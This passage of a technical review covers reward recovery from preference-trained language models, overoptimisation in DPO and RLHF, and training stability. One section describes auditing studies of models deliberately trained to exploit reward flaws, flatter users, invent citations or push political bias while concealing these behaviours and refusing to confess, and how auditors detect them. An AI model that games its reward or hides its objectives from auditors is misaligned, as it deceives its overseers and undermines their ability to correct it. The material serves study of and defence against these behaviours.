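*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest release, in which the Allen Institute for AI published the checkpoint from every stage, along with the data and code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a similar release for the previous generation. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists intermediate checkpoints, both fine-tuned and DPO, for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the related Tülu 3 models, all of which anyone could download without special permission in autumn 2026.

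An auditor of Olmo 3 Instruct can also compare the recovered reward with the developers' stated intentions. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of answers in the preference data to encourage concise replies. If that worked, the implicit reward of the DPO checkpoint should be higher for the shorter of two equally good answers. If it is higher for the longer one, either the adjustment was too weak or something else in the data outweighed it.

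Other releases lack models that an auditor needs for comparison. With Gemma 2, the log ratio between the final and pretrained models combines the effects of preference training with everything the model learned from example answers. Qwen 3 32B has no public base model, and substituting another company's model would add the differences between the two companies' models to the recovered reward. Outside auditors of closed models cannot use even the sampling methods that worked in the known-reward experiments, because those methods compare text from before and after training, and outsiders can sample only the finished model.

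### Later training on automatically checked tasks

After DPO, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 go through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a maths result with the known solution or by running the model's code. Each final model therefore differs from its DPO policy.

As with several rounds of DPO, the changes from the two stages add up. If DPO raised the log-probability of a flattering reply by 3 relative to a blunt one, and RLVR then lowered it by 2, an auditor comparing the final model with the fine-tuned one would see only a third of the DPO stage's effect. The auditor needs the DPO checkpoint to separate the effects of the two stages.

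For the RLVR stage, the reward is often known already because the developer published the checking program, so this stage is a good test of how far the log-ratio formula can be trusted. Suppose the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, beta is 0.1, and training raises the model's success rate on a problem from 40% to 80%. The odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 6, so the recovered gap is 0.1 × log 6, or 0.18, while the true gap is 1. The recovered gap is too small because training stopped short of the optimum, where the model would solve this problem more than 99.9% of the time. If a developer trained without a KL penalty, there would be no beta, and the size of the log ratio would depend largely on how long training ran.

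An auditor can still use the log ratio to find side effects. Since the checker gives every correct solution the same score, optimal training would leave the relative probabilities of two correct solutions unchanged. If the final model has shifted towards the longer one, some other part of the training process must have caused it. But an auditor shouldn't assume that the last stage rewarded only checkable facts, because Ettinger and colleagues extended it to general chat.

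One branch of the project, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, avoids the problem of mixed stages. It goes straight from the pretrained model to reinforcement learning on maths, code and precise instructions, so there is one starting checkpoint and one stage of training. Researchers could use it to test reward recovery on a public model without training one themselves.

### Whose values a reward model contains

Knowing the training reward exactly doesn't settle whose preferences it reflects. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models built from Llama or Gemma language models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference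 data. The one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built from Llama to variations of "Freedom".

To test whether this pattern was general, they used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and *communion* words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just how common a word is.

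The difference was moderate, with an effect size of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. It was also relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both the Gemma and Llama reward models. On average, those ten tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

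Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words, both in their chat versions and in their pretrained versions. The researchers then treated the log ratio between the Llama and Gemma chat models as an implicit reward, the one that would turn Gemma into Llama. In its raw form this was unusable, because the largest ratios belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, *p* and *q*:

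$$\text{score}=\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

"Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 tokens, while "Love" ranked second to last, just above a Markdown formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Llama was not trained from Gemma, so this reward only describes how the two models differ. The weighting also makes changes in likely tokens count for more than changes in rare ones. If one token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and another's from 0.0001 to 0.001, the second has the larger log ratio (2.30 against 0.18), but the first has the larger weighted score (0.10 against 0.001). This is sensible for finding differences that users will notice, but it would hide a rare harmful answer that training had made ten times as likely.

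Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. It took around 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of the gap. When they started from Qwen, a third model family, 100,000 pairs were not enough. They trained only a small set of added weights, so training all the weights might have narrowed the gap further. The evidence also comes mainly from one-word answers, which are far simpler than the replies auditors usually care about.

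The result affects explicit and implicit rewards differently. Suppose a reference model gives "Freedom" three times the probability of "Love", and no labeller compared the two words. An explicit reward model built from that reference model might inherit the preference and score "Freedom" 0.2 higher. With a beta of 0.1, optimal RLHF would then raise the odds from 3 to 1 to about 22 to 1. The log ratio would recover the 0.2 gap, but that gap would not be the labellers' preference.

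After DPO, the odds might stay at 3 to 1 in favor of "Freedom". The implicit reward would then be equal for both words, though users would still see "Freedom" more often. The base model influences DPO too, because what the policy learns about unfamiliar answers depends on how the base model represents them.

### Fitting value weights to a model's answers

Auditors of closed models can still ask which trade-offs best explain the models' answers. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) borrows a model of polite speech from psychology. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model is given the expert's rating of the cake out of five stars, then picks the expert's reply from eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

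The psychological model assumes that a speaker in situation *s* chooses phrase *u* with probability

$$P(u\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\alpha\big[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\big]\Big)$$

*U*<sub>inf</sub> is high if a listener would infer the right number of stars, and *U*<sub>soc</sub> is high if the listener would infer a large number. *U*<sub>pre</sub> is high if the listener would conclude that the speaker balances honesty and kindness in a particular proportion, φ, where 1 means pure honesty. The weights ω and the proportion φ are estimated from the answers, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase. This method is inverse reinforcement learning with Boltzmann rationality and a short list of features chosen in advance.

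The estimates changed as expected with instructions. When Murthy and colleagues told Claude, Gemini and GPT models to be informative, φ and the weight on information rose. When they told the models to make the listener feel good, φ fell sharply, but the weight on appearances rose more than the social weight. The name of a weight is therefore a poor guide to what it captures, and an auditor who looked only at the "social" weight would have missed the change.

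On held-out answers, the fitted values had an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for randomly chosen values. The fit is therefore informative, though halving the error of a random guess is not hard. Comparing the fit with a simple table of how often each model chose each phrase would show how much the psychological theory adds.

Murthy and colleagues also trained eight open models, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets, and two training methods (DPO and PPO). The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the training method, which agrees with what Christian and colleagues found inside reward models. The PPO runs are weak evidence about preference data because they all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, regardless of the dataset. Since that reward is known, researchers could check more directly by scoring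 the eight phrases with ArmoRM in each scenario and seeing whether the fitted weights moved in the direction its scores favour.

These weights describe how a finished model behaves in one kind of situation. Without an earlier checkpoint, an auditor can't use them to distinguish what preference training added from what was there before. The weights also cover only the values on the list.

### Models with deliberately hidden behaviours

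In the known-reward experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. A harder test is to ask an auditor to find a model's secret behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it did so. Three of four teams found the hidden behaviour, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

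Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, then trained it not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model write many openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

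None of the 13 tool configurations recovers a reward or even compares the target's probabilities with those of the original Llama model. The two later studies of such models discussed below do not test reward recovery either. Murthy and colleagues suggest applying their method to a model trained to be sycophantic, but leave this to future work.

The closest thing to such a test is a small experiment by Christian and colleagues. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to use ten words associated with authority more often, then checked which scores could identify those words from the model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning. Their weighted log ratio did best, so comparing checkpoints can expose an implanted preference without the auditor guessing it first. But they chose the winning score using this same experiment, and a preference for ten single words is much easier to find than a behaviour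 spread over whole conversations.

Most AuditBench behaviours would be harder to detect. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An auditor could compare the implicit rewards of a glowing review and a critical one, both when the user mentions working at Anthropic and when they don't, but only someone who already suspected this behaviour would think to write that prompt.

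The log ratio would also mean something different here than it does after DPO, because Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviours without any reward, by fine-tuning on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviours. The ratio would describe what the added training made more likely, which is useful to an auditor, but there is no original reward to compare it with. They then trained half of the models not to confess, using KTO, a direct alignment algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The original Llama model has no hidden behaviour to confess, so a comparison with it could miss this last stage.

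Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, show that the way researchers build test models can affect the results. They examined 80 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow secret decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. The fine-tuning had damaged the models' general ability to converse, and some gave no explanation for their decisions. Retraining them with DPO repaired much of the damage. The logit lens, an interpretability method that reads likely words from a model's intermediate activations, then improved most on the models that had recovered most.

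Such damage would probably disrupt reward recovery too. If fine-tuning made every ordinary sentence less likely, the log ratios would mostly reflect that drop, and the implanted preference could be hard to see. Test models trained with DPO avoid some of this and have a definite implicit reward. Wang, Bau and Wallace released a set of medical models that would suit a first test. One was trained to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis too readily when the patient is a woman. Researchers could take case descriptions that differ only in the patient's sex and compare the implicit reward of that diagnosis with the reward of the correct one. The bias would appear as a greater preference for the rheumatoid arthritis diagnosis when the patient is a woman.

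Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a small share of a model's trainable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden form of the behaviour tends to learn it more readily. This difference distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were built from, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. The researchers chose models that showed their behaviours clearly, and haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

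Their experiment would make a convenient benchmark for reward recovery because it includes the examples, the test models and the original model. Researchers could calculate the log ratio between each test model and the original on the same examples, without any training, and see whether it separates the models equally well. This method might fail for behaviours that appear only in special contexts, because the two models may not differ on prompts that don't trigger those behaviours.

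## Training experiments: overoptimisation with and without a reward model

Training on preferences for too long can make a model worse. During this *overoptimisation* in RLHF, the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers deteriorate. DPO policies deteriorate in a similar way, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. The reward an auditor recovers from such a policy may favour answers that no labeller judged.

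### Training against an imperfect reward

Measuring overoptimisation requires a proxy reward, usually a reward model, which training optimises, and a gold reward, which stands in for true quality. People could supply the gold reward, but having them judge answers from every stage of many training runs would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human labellers.

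Their gold reward was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or *best-of-n* sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates *n* answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track both rewards throughout.

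The gold reward rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the starting policy, these curves fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the KL coefficient. The PPO curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β*d*. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the peak is at a *d* of 7.4, or a KL divergence of 55, and the gold reward there is 1.48 above its starting value. The gain falls to 0.88 at a divergence of 225 and to zero at 403. The proxy reward rises throughout, roughly in proportion to *d*.

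Larger proxies left α for PPO almost unchanged and lowered β, so the peak is higher and comes at a larger divergence. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak to a divergence of 106 and raises it to 1.86. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

One example uses a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

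Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. An answer's expected gold score is then half its proxy score, so it keeps rising as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

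The KL penalty, which developers add partly to prevent this, didn't help much. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Because the gold model defines quality in their experiment, the experiment also leaves out the errors real labellers make when they prefer an answer that only looks right.

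### Answers that nobody judged

DPO has no reward model that scores new answers during training, so its overoptimisation needs a somewhat different explanation. Its loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of two answers in the data. It does not directly limit how the probability of any other answer changes.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the only label marks A as better than B. Beta is 1. The table shows the reference model and two policies that training could produce.

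| | A | B | C | Lead of A over B in implicit reward | DPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy that moves probability to C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Policy that leaves C alone | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.20 | 2.3 | 0.10 |

Both policies make A ten times as probable as B, so they have the same loss. But one of them has cut the preferred answer to a quarter of its original probability and nearly always gives an answer that wasn't in any comparison.

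That policy's implicit rewards are −1.39 for A, −3.69 for B and 1.49 for C. They describe the policy correctly, since training did make C more probable. But an auditor who took them for the labellers' preferences would report that a labeller has a 95% chance of preferring C to A, and the data contains no evidence for this.

An explicit reward model trained on the same label would have no more information about C, and might also give it too high a reward. In RLHF, however, the policy would start to generate C during training, so the developer could notice it and collect labels for it. Standard DPO never samples from the policy, so the developer might not see C until training is over.

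Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a starker example. If one labeller prefers the first of two answers and another prefers the second, the loss is lowest when both answers have equal implicit rewards. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them achieves this, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to a third answer. They also trained a small recurrent network with a single preference between two paths through a tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, though for DPO the amount varied a lot between runs. They kept the data scarce to exaggerate the effect. Real preference datasets have many more labels, but they still cover a tiny share of the answers a language model could write.

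### Overoptimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

To see whether this matters in practice, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used all three losses, each with seven values of beta, to vary how far the policies could move from the reference model (their KL budgets). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the win rate was used in place of the gold reward.

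For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with large KL budgets often did best after training on a quarter of the data, about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse. Developers often train for one full pass over a preference dataset, so a policy can peak long before a normal run ends.

The evaluation used 256 posts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and a small dip in one run could be noise. The same pattern across losses and model sizes is much stronger evidence. DPO and SLiC also produced it with another model, Gemma 2 2B, and another dataset, Anthropic's human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

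The PPO formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore supports a rise and fall in win rate, but not the logarithmic formula in particular.

IPO kept the divergence lower than the other two losses did, and performance declined less, which fits IPO's fixed target for the gap between the two answers. Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest from the reference and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

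Gao and colleagues had found almost no effect of policy size on the point where the gold reward peaked, although they compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A larger reward model did help in their experiments. A DPO policy also acts as its own reward model, which could explain why making it larger helps here. An experiment could test this by varying the policy size and the reward model size in RLHF, and training DPO policies of the same sizes for comparison.

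For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Accurate ranking of held-out pairs therefore doesn't rule out overoptimisation.

Length explained part of the drift. On answers that each policy wrote, length predicted the log ratio best for the smallest models and for policies kept close to the reference. Sampling answers from the policy automatically produces some of this relation, but that alone wouldn't explain why it is strongest in small models. Penalising length during training changed the relation between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline in win rate, so length can't be the only fault that these policies exploit.

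These results don't establish whether DPO overoptimises sooner than RLHF. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained only direct alignment algorithms, and their curves can't be compared directly with those for PPO, because the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation in different methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, for example, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to reach the same proxy reward.

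### When preferred answers become less probable

In the A, B and C example, the policy that moved probability to C also made the preferred answer less probable. Real DPO runs often make preferred answers less probable too, partly because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those answers.

A model can improve while the log-probability of the preferred answers falls moderately. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rates against this fall and found that quality rose at first and declined only after the fall had become large. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same in larger models, Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, then used a leading reward model to compare their answers to 433 prompts with those of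 GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chat models.

Open-ended answers were best when the preferred answers had a moderate probability. Widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers didn't reliably improve quality, and DPO and IPO models with very wide gaps tended to get worse after 1,000 steps, about half of the UltraFeedback data. Scores on factual questions, however, were better when the preferred answers stayed probable. A developer who stops training where open-ended answers are best may therefore lose some factual recall.

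Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs. The first is a drop in the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability among them. For example, if the preferred answer's next word has a 90% chance and its only rival has 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. As training lowers the preferred word to 50%, entropy rises to 1 bit. If training then lowers it to 10%, entropy falls back to 0.47 bits because the rival now has 90%. For DPO and IPO, the point where entropy started to fall often coincided with the peak in quality. The second sign is a loss of probability from the top ten tokens to the rest of the vocabulary. This was the warning sign for the hinge loss, under which entropy kept rising. An auditor could calculate either measure from token probabilities, but would need checkpoints from several stages of training to see when it changes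 direction.

When training lowers the probability of the preferred answer, the effect depends mainly on which answers gain the lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall *likelihood displacement* and describe it as benign if the gaining answers are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their simplest test, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place. When "No" was preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

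This can happen because a language model represents each word by a list of numbers, and words with related meanings have related lists. In a simplified model with one number per word, suppose "No" is −1, "Never" is −2 and "Yes" is +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the model's internal state in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1. Each word's raw score changes by its own number times the size of the step, so a step of 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1, lowers "Never" by 2 and raises "Yes" by 1. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* couldn't produce this effect in its word-by-word calculation because it held the internal states fixed.

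The same thing happened in safety training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and labelled refusals as preferred. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers (A and B) were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO then made harmful answers (C) more common, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

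An auditor of that Llama model would recover a reward that contradicts the labels. Across all prompts, the odds of a harmful answer rose almost sixfold, so harmful answers as a group gained 1.76 times beta in implicit reward over refusals. Yet in every labelled pair of a refusal and a harmful answer, the refusal was the preferred answer. The auditor would be right that DPO made the model more harmful, but wrong to conclude that the developer or the labellers had rewarded harm. Only the preference data could show whether they had.

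### Choosing more distinct pairs

Razin, Malladi and colleagues trace displacement to pairs whose two answers look alike to the model. They measure the likeness with the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). For each answer, they add up the internal states from which the model predicts its tokens. With *S*<sub>w</sub> as the sum for the preferred answer and *S*<sub>l</sub> as the sum for the rejected one, the score is

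$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2$$

To test it, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the scores, the more the preferred answers' probability fell. The number of edits separating the two answers in a pair didn't predict the fall.

The refusal experiment used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores after adjusting for length. These were mostly pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. DPO on this set raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Filtering directly addresses the fault when some pairs already contain harmful answers, because training on the labels then makes those answers less likely. It can't help with a kind of answer that doesn't appear in the data.

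### Adding a supervised term

Another common remedy is to add −λ log π(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) to the DPO loss, which penalises the policy when the preferred answer becomes improbable. With λ = 1, this adds 2.30 to the loss of the policy that moved its probability to C and only 0.32 to the loss of the policy that left C alone, so the two policies no longer have the same loss.

In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more. Shi and colleagues tried four weights for the term with three values of beta. The term had little effect on quality where it barely changed the probability of the preferred answers. It can also raise that probability too far, which lowers quality. They conclude that the term can control the probability of preferred answers but doesn't by itself prevent overoptimisation.

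The term also changes what an auditor recovers. In the A, B and C example, the combined loss keeps falling as the probability of A approaches 1, which takes probability from C as well as from B. The implicit reward of C would then be strongly negative, even though nobody had judged C. The log ratio now mixes the labellers' preference with the effect of training the model to imitate the preferred answers, and the auditor would need at least to know λ to separate the two.

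### A stronger penalty for large changes

Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that the KL penalty is too weak for answers the reference model seldom gives. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and beta is 0.1, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective can make an answer up to e<sup>10</sup> (about 22,000) times as likely as it was under the reference model. The data will contain few or no examples of a rare answer, so its estimated reward could easily be wrong.

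Their method, χPO, adds a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which depends on the average ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's and not on the average logarithm of that ratio. This rises much faster when a rare answer becomes common. With both penalties in place, the largest possible increase is roughly 1 + 1/β, or about 11 in the same example. In the DPO loss, the change takes one line of code. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio *z* = π/π<sub>ref</sub>, χPO uses

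$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

It also limits the size of the gap between the two answers.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers. The reference model gives a decent answer half the time, two rare answers 0.5% of the time each, and a poor answer otherwise. The true reward is 0.5 for the decent answer, 1 for one rare answer, and 0 for the other rare answer and the poor one. There is about a 13% chance that none of 100 labelled pairs contains a rare answer. Suppose the learner correctly assumes that one of the rare answers is the best but, with no data on either, picks the wrong one. The table shows the results of both methods with this mistaken reward when beta is 0.1.

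| | Decent answer | Wrongly favoured answer | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO produces a worse model than the one it started from and makes every answer in the data less probable. χPO makes the same error about the reward but shifts much less probability because of it. A larger beta would also protect DPO, but DPO would then learn less from the correct labels. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't solve this problem in general.

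Their main theorem is that χPO, with a suitable beta, does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers adequately. Comparable guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every policy that training could reach. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the best policy for the new objective. Its error bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the bound is little help in estimating how many labels a real model would need.

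An auditor of a χPO model would have to replace the log ratio with β(*z* + log *z*). The difference is largest for the answers whose probability rose most. If a model has made an answer 4.45 times as probable, as with C, the log ratio is 1.49, but the correct expression gives 5.94 when β is 1.

### Labelling fresh answers

Whichever of these changes the developer makes to the loss, someone still has to judge whether C is a good answer. If the developer samples from the drifted policy, 89% of the answers will be C, and a few comparisons between A and C will show whether the drift was a mistake. If it was, the next round of training can correct it.

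Gao and colleagues estimate how much such rounds could help in RLHF. If the developer collects new labels and trains a new reward model after each of *k* equal steps in *d*, and α and β stay the same, the final gold reward increases by β*d* log *k*. In the earlier example, stopping at the original peak gave a gold reward of 1.48, and covering the same distance in four rounds would give 3.53. They extrapolate this from single-round training and expect the estimate to fail when the steps become very small. Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback collected during training reduced overoptimisation, but add that such feedback is expensive and often impractical.

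The timing of the samples matters. In the refusal experiment, both answers in each pair came from the model just before training, and displacement still shifted it towards harmful answers. As training changed the model, those samples stopped matching the answers it would give. If Razin, Malladi and colleagues had paused partway and sampled again, many of the new pairs would have contained a harmful answer, and training on the labels could have made such answers less likely.

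In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look for a substitute that uses only the existing data. They multiply the loss by an importance ratio, a weight that accounts for the reference model's distribution. Importance sampling reweights data from one distribution so that it better represents another. This could slow a policy's drift, but no choice of weights can show how a labeller would judge a response that is missing from the dataset's comparisons.

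## Comparisons of training stability and final quality

Developers often choose DPO because they consider it more stable than RLHF. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes DPO as stable and convenient in many settings, but also describes the results of preference training as highly sensitive to the quality and distribution of the data. Both descriptions can be right, because "stability" covers several things that researchers can measure separately:

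- whether a run collapses and leaves the model worse than before;
- how much the result changes with the training settings and the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the data;
- how much the result depends on who or what wrote the answers in the preference data.

### Settings, seeds and collapsed runs

PPO is hard to train because the sampling, value network, clipping range and KL coefficient all have to work well at once. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that PPO often includes an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy from settling on a few answers too early. GRPO, a newer variant of PPO, replaces the value network with a comparison of several answers to the same prompt. It still has a KL coefficient to tune, and its policies' answers can become less varied.

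Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much such details matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on programming problems from the APPS collection, with a reward of 10 for code that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The percentages below are the share of programming problems solved within five attempts, and each row adds one change to the row above.

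| Training | Introductory problems | Competition problems | Dialogue reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before PPO | 38.6% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO, 64 answers per batch | 18.0% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| Advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| Larger batches | 42.3% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| Moving reference model | 44.4% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

The *advantage* is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the value network's prediction, and normalising it keeps its size similar from batch to batch. The moving reference model is a running average of the policy's weights. Testing only basic PPO would suggest that PPO halves a model's ability to solve easy programming problems. On dialogue, basic PPO achieved almost all of the gain, so PPO is more fragile on some tasks than on others.

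DPO has fewer settings, but its results depend heavily on beta and the number of training steps. With a small beta, the policy's performance can peak after a quarter of the data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO at length in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and got much higher scores than earlier work had reported. A comparison can therefore favour whichever method the researchers tuned more carefully.

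The random seed can also greatly change the size of DPO's implicit rewards. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports four DPO runs on Qwen3-8B that differed only in their seed. After 1,000 steps, the margins between preferred and rejected answers were 152, 348, 785 and 2,219. IPO's margin stayed bounded, and six other models showed the same contrast between the two losses. If these margins are gaps between log ratios, then with the beta of 0.1 even the smallest implies that a labeller would choose the preferred answer 99.99998% of the time. The loss is almost flat by then, so an auditor could recover reward gaps that differ 14-fold between models trained on the same data with the same settings.

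The quality of a DPO model's answers can still be consistent across seeds, at least on a narrow task. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B with five seeds to put its own internal activations into words. DPO raised the score for capturing the gist by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across seeds.

Training sometimes collapses with both families of methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At the smallest size, CISPO, a reinforcement learning method, cut accuracy from 19.56% to 0.15%. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports that ORPO, a direct alignment algorithm that needs no reference model, lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average score over eight kinds of task from 6.33 to 2.12. On SmolLM-3B, however, ORPO did exactly as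 well as DPO. A single collapsed run may therefore reflect an unsuitable setting more than the method itself.

Small teams may reasonably prefer the method that works with less tuning. *StatLLaMA* (2026) describes an attempt to build a statistics model with GRPO. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems ranged from 54.0% to 57.2% across three configurations. The team then switched to DPO, which scored 57.9% from the same starting model.

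### Preference data from another source

Xu and colleagues also tested DPO on answers unlike those its starting model would produce. The starting model was trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, while the preference pairs came from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Helpfulness below is relative to a model released by the SafeRLHF team.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
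| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
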